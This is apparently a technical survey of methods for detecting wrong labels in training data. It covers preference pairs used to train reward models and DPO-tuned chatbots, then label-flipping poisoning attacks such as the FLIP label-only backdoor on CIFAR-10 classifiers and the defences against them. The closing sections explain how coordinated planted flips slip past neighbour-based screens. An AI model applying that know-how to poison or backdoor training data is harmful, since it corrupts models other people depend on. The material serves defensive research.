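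They also tried giving every pair a soft label equal to σ of its preference strength. A pair with strength −3 then has a 5% target for the labelled response, which is almost a flip, while a pair with strength −0.1 has a 47.5% target and teaches the model very little. Soft labels match the earlier calculation better than a single cut-off does.

GPT-4-turbo judged whether the chatbots benefited by comparing their responses with those of a chatbot trained in the ordinary way. Each cell gives wins and losses over 100 prompts, and the rest were ties. The adaptive margin trains the model to produce larger margins on pairs with higher strength, without correcting any labels.

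| Method | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the lowest-strength labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |
| Adaptive margin only | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |

Correcting labels made a large difference for harmful requests but a much smaller one for helpfulness, where soft labels helped slightly and flipping labels neither helped nor hurt overall. On the summaries, the adaptive margin did as well as soft labels, so the gain there probably has little to do with label errors.

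Other studies have removed pairs instead. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, kept pairs with large reward differences, which improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained with them. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared training on different halves of an HH-RLHF sample. The half with the lowest loss gave a better reward model than the half with the highest loss or the half whose loss varied most. In both studies, the discarded pairs include correctly labeled pairs with similarly good responses as well as errors, so the results don't show how many discarded labels were wrong.

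### Comparing a base model with a proxy

A margin can also be measured before and after training. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, use a base model and a proxy, which is the same model after training on all the pairs. Their margins are differences in the log-probability that the language model itself gives to the two responses, so they need no separate reward model. The filter has two steps:

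1. Remove a pair if its margin is negative under the base model and even lower under the proxy.
2. Randomly drop many of the remaining pairs whose proxy margin is close to zero.

Step 1 would remove a pair whose margin fell from −4 before training to −9 afterwards, but not one whose margin rose from −4 to −1. Training on a pair should raise its margin, so if the margin falls, the other pairs must have lowered it by more than the pair's own label raised it. AUM measures the same opposition between the effect of a wrong label and that of the surrounding examples.

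The printed formula for step 2 keeps the pairs with small margins and drops those with large ones. The text describes the opposite, so the formula presumably has a sign error.

Filtering out about 6% of pairs raised four small language models' win rates against the original models by 2 to 4 percentage points, after correction for response length. In a test on one of the four, filtering out 10% helped most. Ru and colleagues did not check whether the removed labels were wrong. Step 2 also targets ambiguous pairs, so the gain may come largely from removing those.

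### Errors that the reward model shares

A reward model trained on noisy pairs learns from the errors that it is supposed to reveal. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected loss on an example as

(1 − ρ) × loss on the right label + ρ × loss on a wrong label,

where ρ is the chance that this kind of example has a wrong label. Their analysis covers ratings of single responses, but the same split applies to pairs. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). That is 2.2 with 10% of labels flipped, 0.85 with 30% and zero with 50%. With 70% flipped it is −0.85, and a screen would flag the 30% of labels that are right.

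The earlier calculation assumed a reward model trained on clean pairs. If the model instead reproduces the label frequencies in data with 10% random flips, a margin of −2 means that 88% of the labels on similar pairs favour the other response. Removing the effect of the flips gives a true preference of (0.88 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20), or about 98%. The probability of a flip is then 0.82, compared with 0.45 from the earlier formula. At a margin of −0.1, the probability is still 0.11. Correcting for the noise therefore makes large negative margins stronger evidence of a flip but has little effect on small ones.

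Averaging ten models does not remove errors that all ten learned from the same labels. Wu describes a real case in UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by a language model. People found a scoring bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

Reward models can also memorise individual labels. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF in the ordinary way, validation accuracy peaked around step 4,500 and then fell. With about 153,000 training pairs and 32 per step, the second pass begins at about step 4,800. It therefore seems safer to compute margins after a single pass, or on pairs held out of training.

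Confident learning uses held-out predictions, but applying it to preference data can be misleading. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a confident learning package, to estimate the noise in five datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, another preference dataset, but only 1 to 6% of the other three. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 single responses, twice the number of pairs. A good response is correctly labelled "rejected" if the other response in its pair is better, but it looks mislabelled on its own. If the model could not predict the labels from single responses at all, its predictions would differ from about half of them, so the 48% figure is not good evidence that half of SHP's labels are wrong.

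Pan and colleagues' own training method compares each label with those of similar responses, using features from a fixed pretrained model, and ignores the worst-fitting share of examples. After they flipped labels in a safety dataset, a model trained this way explained 77% of the variance in the clean test labels, compared with 64% for ordinary training. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors have patterns similar to those of correct labels.

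### Swapping labels in HH-RLHF

Wu measured how reward models change as the number of flipped labels grows. He randomly swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels on 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. He trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five random seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three seeds) as reward models, each for one pass over the training data.

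For DeBERTa, test accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The mean reward margin was much more sensitive to swapped labels. Based on fitted curves, it halved with 16.3% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. These swaps were in addition to any errors already in HH-RLHF.

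The difference arises because accuracy depends only on the sign of a margin. If 80% of people prefer a response, a model that matches the label frequencies gives it a margin of 1.4. With 30% of labels swapped, 62% of the labels still favour that response, so the margin shrinks to 0.5 but stays positive. By this reasoning, the mean margin should halve at 25% swapped labels or earlier. DeBERTa's result fits this, but Gemma's doesn't. Gemma's halving point also lies between the tested levels of 30% and 50%, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

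Stable accuracy also hid changes in individual predictions. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa changed its preferred response on 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because nearly as many predictions became right as became wrong. Some of these predictions would probably differ between any two training runs.

Margins shrink as the data get worse, so a screen with a fixed cut-off such as −3 flags fewer pairs. Checking a fixed number of pairs with the lowest margins avoids this, although the ranking also deteriorates. With 50% of labels swapped, the rewards tended to increase with response length (rank correlation 0.39), so a screen based on such a model would tend to flag pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter response.

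Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. That model's own picks improved the score by 0.335, while those of the model trained with 50% swaps improved it by practically nothing. The scores the 50% model gave its own picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from. The model used for scoring was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so this test cannot reveal errors already in those labels.

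### Easy and hard pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively, by margin. Swapping the pairs with the highest margins (the easy ones) left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping those with the lowest margins (the hard ones) nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's preferred response changed on 40% of test pairs after the hard swaps, 23% after the easy ones, and 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

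Wu argues that pairs with margins near zero contribute most to what a reward model learns. Such a pair does have about ten times as much influence on training as one with a margin of 3. But Wang and colleagues found that a reward model learned almost nothing from the pairs with margins closest to zero, and that flipping the labels of those with the most negative margins helped. Wu's result for the "lowest" margins is hard to reconcile with these findings, whichever of the two groups "lowest" refers to. The two studies used different models and may have computed the margins differently, so the result needs replication.

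If this holds up, the most harmful flips are in the pairs where the margin is least useful for detecting them. At a margin of −0.1 and a flip rate of 10%, a reviewer would have to check about nine flagged pairs to find one flip, and might not recognise it because the responses are almost equally good. Collecting several independent labels for each close pair would at least show how much people disagree.

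## Screening preference pairs while a language model is tuned on them

Many developers skip the separate reward model and tune the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO computes a margin for every pair during training, so a screen can correct a suspicious label in the same step that would otherwise train the chatbot on it.

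### The implicit reward margin

In RLHF, the chatbot π learns to produce responses with high rewards while staying close to a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the chatbot from before this stage. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over the chatbot's responses, where β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, derive DPO from the solution to this problem:

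π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward margin:

m = β [ln(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − ln(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))],

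where y_c is again the response labelled as preferred and y_r the other one. DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(m), and adjusts the chatbot to minimise it.

Here is an invented pair with β = 0.1:

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as preferred | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Other | −35 | −38 | −3 |

The implicit margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which corresponds to 62% of people preferring the first response. With the label flipped, it would be −0.5. The tuned model still gives the other response about seven times the probability of the preferred one, so the plain log-probability difference that Ru and colleagues use is −2. The implicit margin is positive because it measures only how tuning has changed the probabilities.

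Every margin is therefore zero at the start of training, so a screen has to wait until the chatbot has learned something. A smaller β also makes the margins smaller. In the previous section's example with 10% of labels flipped, a flip became more likely than not at a margin of −2.2. The experiments described below mostly use β = 0.01, where a margin of −2.2 requires the two log-probability changes to differ by 220. Both of the following methods therefore divide the margins by their current spread.

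### PLC-DPO

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat every pair as being in one of three states. In a clean pair the label is right, in a flipped pair it is reversed, and in a tie neither response is clearly better. Each training step works as follows:

1. Standardise the margin: z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are a running mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
2. Compute a score for each state: a_clean + z/0.55, a_flip − z/0.55 and a_tie − |z|/1.15. The constants a set the starting preference among the states.
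3. Turn the scores into three weights that add up to 1, in proportion to their exponentials.
4. Mix three losses by these weights: −ln σ(m) for clean, −ln σ(−m) for flipped, and ln(1 + e^|m|) for ties, which is lowest at a margin of zero.
5. Blend the result with the ordinary DPO loss, relying on it more when one state clearly dominates.

The first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO. The numbers here are for the paper's default settings, but the paper does not give the constants a. If these constants are equal, a pair with z = −1 gets weights of 2% for clean, 91% for flipped and 6% for a tie. After step 5, at full strength, about 70% of the pair's loss pushes towards the reversed label and 26% towards the label as given.

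With 20% of the labels flipped, the flip weight distinguished flipped pairs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.731. It averaged 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on unaltered ones, but there were four times as many unaltered pairs, so about 62% of the total flip weight fell on them. Some of those pairs probably already had wrong labels. On 8,000 held-out pairs without added flips, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip weight predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are not calibrated probabilities and should not be used to audit the data.

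A method that uses the model being trained to screen preference pairs can reinforce that model's early mistakes. In a test of this risk, extending the ordinary DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.734. The correction also starts slowly, with only 1.9% of its total weight applied in the first fifth of training.

The results were much worse in another test, which flipped the labels of "hard pairs", a term the paper doesn't define. The AUROC was 0.293 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.493 with 20% and 0.592 with 30%. At 5%, flipped pairs had an average flip weight of 0.074 and the others 0.275, so the method rated the flipped labels as more reliable. This could happen if the hard pairs were those where the model already disagreed with the original label, because flipping such a label makes it agree with the model.

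The tie state is not very selective either. Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of responses that had equal scores, then applied a model trained on the original data to the new set. The tie weight identified the replaced pairs with an AUROC of 0.619, lower than the flip weight's 0.659, even though these pairs had no preference to reverse.

### Reliability weights

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, correct only labels that the model contradicts. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of its label as

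w·p + (1 − w)(1 − p),

where p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the preference as labelled. At w = 1 the pair trains as in ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the probability is one half whatever the model predicts, so the pair teaches it nothing, and at w = 0 the label is fully reversed.

If the weight w for each pair could be set freely, the method could discount any label that contradicts the model. A penalty on −ln w prevents this. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply as w starts to fall, so mild contradictions leave the weight at exactly 1. It flattens out as w falls further, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite. Training alternates between updating the weights with a short formula and updating the language model.

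Before each weight update, the method divides the margins by a robust estimate of their spread. Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the mean. The difference matters because the average margin becomes positive as the model learns the labels. Suppose the margins have a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4. The table shows PLC-DPO's flip weight, again with equal constants, and RW-DPO's reliability weight with the settings from its language-model experiments:

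| Margin | PLC-DPO, flip weight | RW-DPO, reliability weight |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 2% | 1 |
| +0.2 | 70% | 1 |
| −0.2 | 98% | 1 |
| −0.8 | over 99% | 0.64 |

In the second row, the model agrees with the label, but less strongly than average, and PLC-DPO already leans towards reversing the label. The method's real constants probably favour "clean" more than the ones in this example do. Even so, in the hard-pair test with 5% of labels flipped, "flipped" was the leading state for 26% of pairs.

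RW-DPO is more conservative. With these settings, the weight never falls below 0.54, so it never reverses a label. However, a weight of 0.64 reduces the influence of a pair with a raw margin near zero to about 28% of normal, because such a pair has almost no influence at a weight of 0.5.

### A limit for any method with one label per pair

Luo and colleagues consider a perfect screen, which knows the true margin d of each pair and sees one label that is equally likely to be faithful or flipped. Even this screen misjudges the label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), because an honest minority preference looks exactly like a flipped label. At a margin of 3, the error rate is 4.7%, or about 950 mistakes in 20,000 pairs.

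For the screen to make no mistakes, 20,000 × e^(−|d|) must be well below 1, so the margins must exceed ln 20,000, or about 9.9. The theorem generalizes this to n pairs, assuming that the pairs are independent, the true margins are known, and each label is either faithful or flipped.

- If every margin has a size of at least (1 + ε) ln n, for some fixed ε > 0, the best test recovers the exact set of flips with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows.
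- If each label is flipped with probability one half, and a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the probability of recovering the exact set tends to 0 for every method that uses one annotation per pair.

The second part should hold for any fixed flip rate, since the screen would still have some fixed chance of misclassifying each close pair. Real preference data contain many close pairs, so no screen will find every flip in them without false alarms. The theorem does not rule out finding most flips. In the example with margins of 3, the screen classifies 95% of the labels correctly.

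Luo and colleagues also prove that a version of their method works when the margin is a linear function of a fixed number of features. The share of flipped labels it misses and the share of correct labels it flags both tend to zero, even if a constant fraction of labels is flipped. The result requires margins that grow faster than ln n and a first DPO fit that points in the right direction.

Systematic errors can violate the last condition even when they affect a minority of pairs. Suppose annotators always choose the longer response, even when the shorter one is better. DPO then learns to prefer longer responses, and RW-DPO starts from that fit and stays near it. The proofs also do not cover the settings used for the language model, where suspicious pairs keep weights above one half.

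### Precision on a language model

In simulations with linear margins, Luo and colleagues flipped the labels only of pairs whose true margin had an absolute value of at least 3.5. RW-DPO found 95% of these flips with 91% precision. PLC-DPO found 99%, but with 35% precision.

They then tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels. RW-DPO's flags, meaning all pairs with a weight below 1 in the second pass over the data, were much less accurate:

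| Labels flipped | Pairs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 30% | 50% |

The precision is about 1.7 to 2.4 times what random flags would achieve. This figure may slightly understate the true precision, because flags on labels that were already wrong in UltraFeedback count as false alarms. At this precision, reversing the flagged labels would do little good at best, so reducing their weights instead was sensible.

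### Effect on the tuned model

A reward model compared the chatbots' responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a chatbot tuned with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. These are the win rates after two passes over the data, averaged over three random seeds. The rDPO method corrects the loss for a known overall flip rate and treats all pairs alike.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
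|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

With either of the newer methods, flipping 30% of the labels did no visible harm after the second pass. After only one pass, however, it lowered RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent from 48.8% to 31.6%, and PLC-DPO's from 48.5% to 32.6%.

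These win rates are poor evidence that the methods find wrong labels. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's correction fell on flipped pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, the share was 43% for RW-DPO and 20% for PLC-DPO, the same as if PLC-DPO had spread its correction at random. Yet the chatbots tuned with the two methods were about equally good.

The chance-level result also seems to contradict the AUROC of 0.731 that Cho and colleagues report. The difference may be due to when the weights were computed. Cho and colleagues trained for a single pass and recorded each pair's weights when the pair was first used, before the model could learn its label. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights with the final model, which had trained on every label twice.

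Part of the gain probably has another cause, because both methods beat ordinary DPO even without added flips, by 11 points after one pass and about 3 after two. Reducing the weight of contradicted pairs makes the remaining margins grow faster, so the chatbot may move further from the reference model in the same training time. With flipped labels, RW-DPO did not improve the chatbot's ability to rank pairs. It ranked 63.0% of clean test pairs correctly on average, compared with 65.2% for ordinary DPO.

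### Predicting flips from features of the pair

FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), by Xu and colleagues, uses the same likelihood as RW-DPO, with 1 − w as the probability of a flip, but predicts that probability from features of the pair. The prediction comes from a logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, their log-probabilities and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the chatbot.

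For each feature, the regression uses only the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. Swapping the responses changes neither value, so the predicted probability is the same whichever response is labelled as preferred. The regression can show that annotators often mislabel pairs of long, similar responses, but judging a particular label also requires the margin.

Pooling information across pairs helps when errors follow such features. In a test with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small model tuned with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 54.1% for the best competing method. But Xu and colleagues used a logistic model on the same kinds of feature to choose which labels to flip, which favours their method. The regression would learn little from flips caused by careless clicks.

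### Should one keep large or small margins?

A developer can also select which pairs to train on instead of correcting labels. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping pairs with large margins. They model annotation errors as random noise added to the true margin before the annotator chooses a response. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The annotator then chooses the preferred response with probability σ(4) = 98% or σ(0) = 50%, an average of 74%. A model trained on such labels learns a margin of about 1.05, roughly half the true value.

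Selecting pairs whose noisy margins are large has the opposite effect. It keeps the pairs on which the noise happened to be +2, so their apparent margin of 4 is too high. Deng and colleagues expect this bias to compensate for the first, though the two may not cancel. Noise is also less likely to reverse a preference when the margin is large.

The method gets implicit margins from a small model tuned on a random part of the data, and external margins from a separate reward model. It converts each margin to a probability that the label is right, then combines the two probabilities with Bayes' rule. Two values of 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so a single low value moves a pair well down the ranking. Several chatbots tuned on the top 10% of UltraFeedback scored 3 to 8 points higher on a standard test than when tuned on the full dataset. Since this discards 90% of the pairs, most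 of the discarded pairs must be correctly labelled.

Wu's experiments, described in the previous section, led him to the opposite conclusion, that pairs with margins near zero contribute most to a reward model. Part of the disagreement comes from using "margin" for two quantities, the external margin and the implicit margin. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between them, and many pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* (2025) also finds that the two can contradict each other, and combines them. A small external margin suggests that the responses are about equally good, while a small implicit margin may only mean that the chatbot has not yet learned a clear preference, in which case the pair is worth keeping.

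Even if the selection works as intended, dropping the small-margin pairs removes most of the information about the scale of the rewards. Luo and colleagues point out that clear-cut pairs show which response is better but almost nothing about that scale. If the true margin is 8, 99.97% of labels favour the better response, and doubling every reward would barely change that. At a margin of 0.5, the share is 62%, and doubling the rewards would raise it to 73%.

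Without the close pairs, a model can keep lowering its loss by making all its margins larger. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend regularisation or early stopping. Those measures limit the model's overconfidence but cannot restore the information the close pairs gave about how divided people are.

### Why flips are harder to find than wrong image labels

An AUROC of 0.731 is low compared with the 0.94 to 0.96 the label-swap test reached on heavily mislabelled images, but close to the test's average of 0.723 on text classification. On those images, over 90% of the test's flags were correct.

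Some of the gap arises because people disagree about which response is better, whereas practically everyone would agree that a picture of a truck labelled "frog" is mislabelled. Suppose people are split 73 to 27 on every pair, and a screen flags each label that goes against the majority. It would flag 73% of the flipped labels and 27% of the faithful ones, for an AUROC of 0.73. With 20% of labels flipped, its precision would be 40%. Real pairs vary, and UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model's ratings instead of a vote, so the match with the measured figures is partly a coincidence. The example still shows that a perfect model of people's preferences could score this low.

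Part of the gap also comes from the models' errors, so better models would narrow it. RW-DPO found 31% of the flips, while the screen in the example finds 73% at the same 40% precision. Ordinary DPO without added flips ranked 67% of clean test pairs correctly, so on new pairs the sign of its margin would contradict about a third of the correct labels. An image classifier trained on thousands of similar pictures per class makes far fewer such mistakes.

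## When the wrong labels were placed on purpose

An attacker can choose which labels to change, so a screen that finds nine in ten accidental errors may find a much smaller share of deliberate ones. The attacker could be a paid annotator who enters wrong answers on purpose. If a spam filter learns from its users' reports, anyone with a mail account can attack it by reporting spam as legitimate.

### Why a screen can miss planted errors

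The screens described so far flag labels that conflict with nearby examples, so they miss a planted error when the conflict is slight. The simplest case is a picture for which the wrong label is plausible, such as a blurred dog that looks much like a cat. Random flips rarely land on such pictures, so a test with random flips is a poor measure of how well a screen catches errors in them.

Planted errors can also make each other look correct. Suppose ten nearly identical pictures of dogs have no other close neighbours, and six of them are labelled "cat". Each of those six has five neighbours labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog", so the neighbour vote accepts the wrong labels and flags the four correct ones. If 3% of labels were wrong independently of each other, the chance of six or more errors in a given group of ten would be about one in seven million. Errors planted by the same author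 are not independent, so this low probability does not apply to them.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found the same weakness when attackers add new examples. Coordinated examples can each pass detectors based on neighbours, training loss or distance to class averages. Adding 3% of such examples raised a spam filter's test error from 3% to 24% despite the detectors. These attackers could also choose the content of the examples, so the figure does not apply to someone who can only change labels.

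### Chosen flips and support vector machines

Researchers have studied deliberate label flips against SVMs since at least 2011. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, compared four optimised ways of choosing which labels to flip with three simple ones on five real datasets, using 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the optimised choices raised the test error to almost 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two classes. With random flips, the test error hardly reached 30%.

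Using a curved boundary did not prevent the damage: on a small artificial dataset, flipping 20 chosen labels out of 200 raised the error of an SVM with a radial kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a curved boundary may even be easier to distort than a straight one. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the learning method completely, so these figures are close to the worst case.

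They also tried flipping only the labels closest to the boundary, which are the hardest for a screen to detect. This was one of the weaker strategies and did no more harm than the other simple ones. Flipping the labels furthest from the boundary worked rather well against linear SVMs, but those flips also have the most negative margins.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, built a defence because they expected an aggressive attacker to flip labels far from the boundary, where the neighbours would have different labels. Their method finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example. If the share with the most common label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the example gets that label.

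They tested it with a linear classifier on tumours, spam emails and handwritten 1s and 7s. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on the tumours, 4.5 on the emails and 6.0 on the digits. In all three cases, relabelling brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on clean labels. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, presumably because it changed some correct labels.

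The test favoured the defence in two ways. Paudice and colleagues used 100 trusted validation examples to choose k, but the training set also had only 100 examples, so the defender could have trained on the trusted ones instead. Their attacker also did not try to avoid detection, and they left attackers who do to future work.

Voting among many small SVMs depends less on where the flipped labels are. Laxman and colleagues train each SVM on a small random subset, with equal chances of drawing from either class, and then give every training example the label that most of the SVMs predict. For a set of 6,093 mushrooms, each subset has fewer than 200 examples. Without equal chances for both classes, an attacker who flips most of the labels in a small class could leave many subsets with hardly any correctly labeled examples of it.

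If a straight boundary separates the clean data and the number of flips is below a certain limit, the SVMs' vote provably recovers the original labels with high probability, whichever labels the attacker flips. The probability of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the number of SVMs grows.

In their experiments, Laxman and colleagues flipped about 2,200 of the mushroom labels. When all the flips went from one class to the other, an ordinary SVM tuned on the noisy data scored 50 to 54% on clean test examples, averaged over the two classes, and the vote scored 97 to 98%. With unaltered labels, the vote scored 98% and the ordinary SVM 100%. They drew the flips at random within each class, so only their proof covers flips chosen deliberately. The proof assumes that a straight boundary separates the classes, which was not true of the real datasets.

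### A backdoor made of labels alone

An attacker may want to keep a model accurate so that its owner does not notice the attack. A backdoor leaves the model accurate on normal inputs but makes it give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over a picture. An ordinary test set does not reveal the backdoor because none of its pictures contain the trigger.

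Backdoor attacks usually put altered pictures into the training data, and many defences look for those pictures. FLIP, an attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh published in 2023, changes only labels. No training picture contains the trigger, so the flipped labels are the only evidence of the attack in the training data.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested how well label screens defend against FLIP. They trained a small image network, ResNet-32, from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 of its 50,000 training labels (3%) flipped. One attack was meant to make the network classify trucks as deer whenever the trigger was present. The network did so for 99.7% of triggered trucks, compared with 0.1% for a network trained on clean labels. Accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

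A second attack aimed to make the network classify dogs as cats, and it succeeded on 94.7% of dog images containing the trigger. A clean network also mistakes some dogs for cats, so a defence can only hope to reduce the attack's success rate to about 6.1%.

### The features matter more than the score

The comparison used two scores from earlier sections. The neighbour check turns the neighbour vote into a score by taking the share of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The class-average check is the margin to class averages. Dey and Islam recomputed each average without the 20% of examples furthest from it, so that the flipped labels would distort it less.

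They then ran the same checks on the same labels with different features. One set came from the attacked network itself. Two came from DINOv2, a public image encoder that learned from pictures without labels and that they did not train any further. The last set came from a ResNet-32 trained on clean labels. A real defender would not have that network, but it shows whether the design of the network or the planted labels are to blame. The table gives the AUPRC, for which chance is 0.03:

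| Features | Trucks, neighbour check | Trucks, class-average check | Dogs, neighbour check | Dogs, class-average check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Small DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Larger DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Network with clean labels | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

For the dogs, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 with the attacked network's features, barely better than chance, compared with 0.967 with the small DINOv2's features and 0.995 with the clean network's. The problem was therefore the training on planted labels rather than the network's design. Features from a network trained with labels work very well for this check until the network fits the planted labels, which moves the mislabelled dogs in among the cats.

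The attacked network's loss was better than its features at detecting the flipped labels, with an AUROC of 0.893 for the trucks and 0.757 for the dogs. Its logit margin gave almost the same results, at 0.891 and 0.766. Both scores came from the finished network. Dey and Islam did not test scores recorded during training, such as AUM, which might find more of the flips.

Changing the features does not help every defence. Activation clustering splits the examples of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one, without comparing any example with its label. Among the pictures labelled "cat", it had an AUROC of 0.903 with the attacked network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. The attacked network has learned to respond to the trigger, so its features for the flipped pictures have something in common. DINOv2 has not learned to respond to the trigger, and its features group these pictures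 by other qualities.

### How many correct labels each defence deletes

The strongest published defence against FLIP was SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to find examples whose features in the attacked network are unusual for their class. The researchers who devised FLIP recommend it. Dey and Islam confirmed that it works against the truck attack, but it deletes a large share of the data.

The next table shows how many correctly labelled pictures each defence has to delete to catch at least 90% of the flips. Spectral signatures is an older method that looks for a single unusual direction in the features of each class. The loss filter uses the attacked network's loss, and the class-average check uses the small DINOv2.

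| Defence | Trucks, correct labels deleted | Dogs, correct labels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Class-average check | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reaches 90% |
| Loss filter | 14,382 | 29,393 |

The figure for the trucks makes SPECTRE look slightly worse than it is, because at that setting it caught 96% of the flips (1,445 of the 10,000 pictures it deleted). But the difference from 69 is far too large for this to explain. On the dogs, SPECTRE caught only 85% of the flips after deleting half of every class. It did much better when given the attacker's target class, catching 83% of the flips while deleting 1,739 correct labels. That is roughly as good as the class-average check, but a defender does not know the target class.

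SPECTRE's scores are also comparable only within a class. Dey and Islam first used it to delete the 2,728 highest-scoring pictures in the whole dataset. This removed only 23% of the flips, because 2,372 of the deleted pictures came from classes other than "cat". Making all 2,728 deletions within the "cat" class would have removed 81%. For the SPECTRE results they report, they deleted the same share of each class, as its designers intended.

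No defender can set a cut-off at 90% recall, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong. A usable rule is to delete every picture for which more than half of the neighbours disagree with the label. With DINOv2 features, this flagged 2,981 pictures in the truck attack and 2,728 in the dog attack. Dey and Islam allowed the class-average check the same number of deletions and retrained the network three times on what remained:

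| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on normal pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class-average check | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class-average check | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

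The class-average check removed the truck backdoor completely and restored most of the lost accuracy. It weakened the dog backdoor, which still worked on about a quarter of dog images with the trigger.

Running DINOv2 once over the dataset, scoring the pictures and retraining took about 1.08 times as long as a single training run. SPECTRE took about twice as long as a single run because it requires first training a network on the suspect labels.

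### Better detection, worse model

Recall is a poor guide to safety when the flips are planted. The neighbour check caught 68% of the flips in the dog attack, which would be a respectable result for accidental errors. But about 485 flips remained, making up 1% of the remaining data, and the retrained network still classified 53.6% of triggered dogs as cats. In the truck attack, the check caught 91% of the flips, leaving about 130, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 8.6%.

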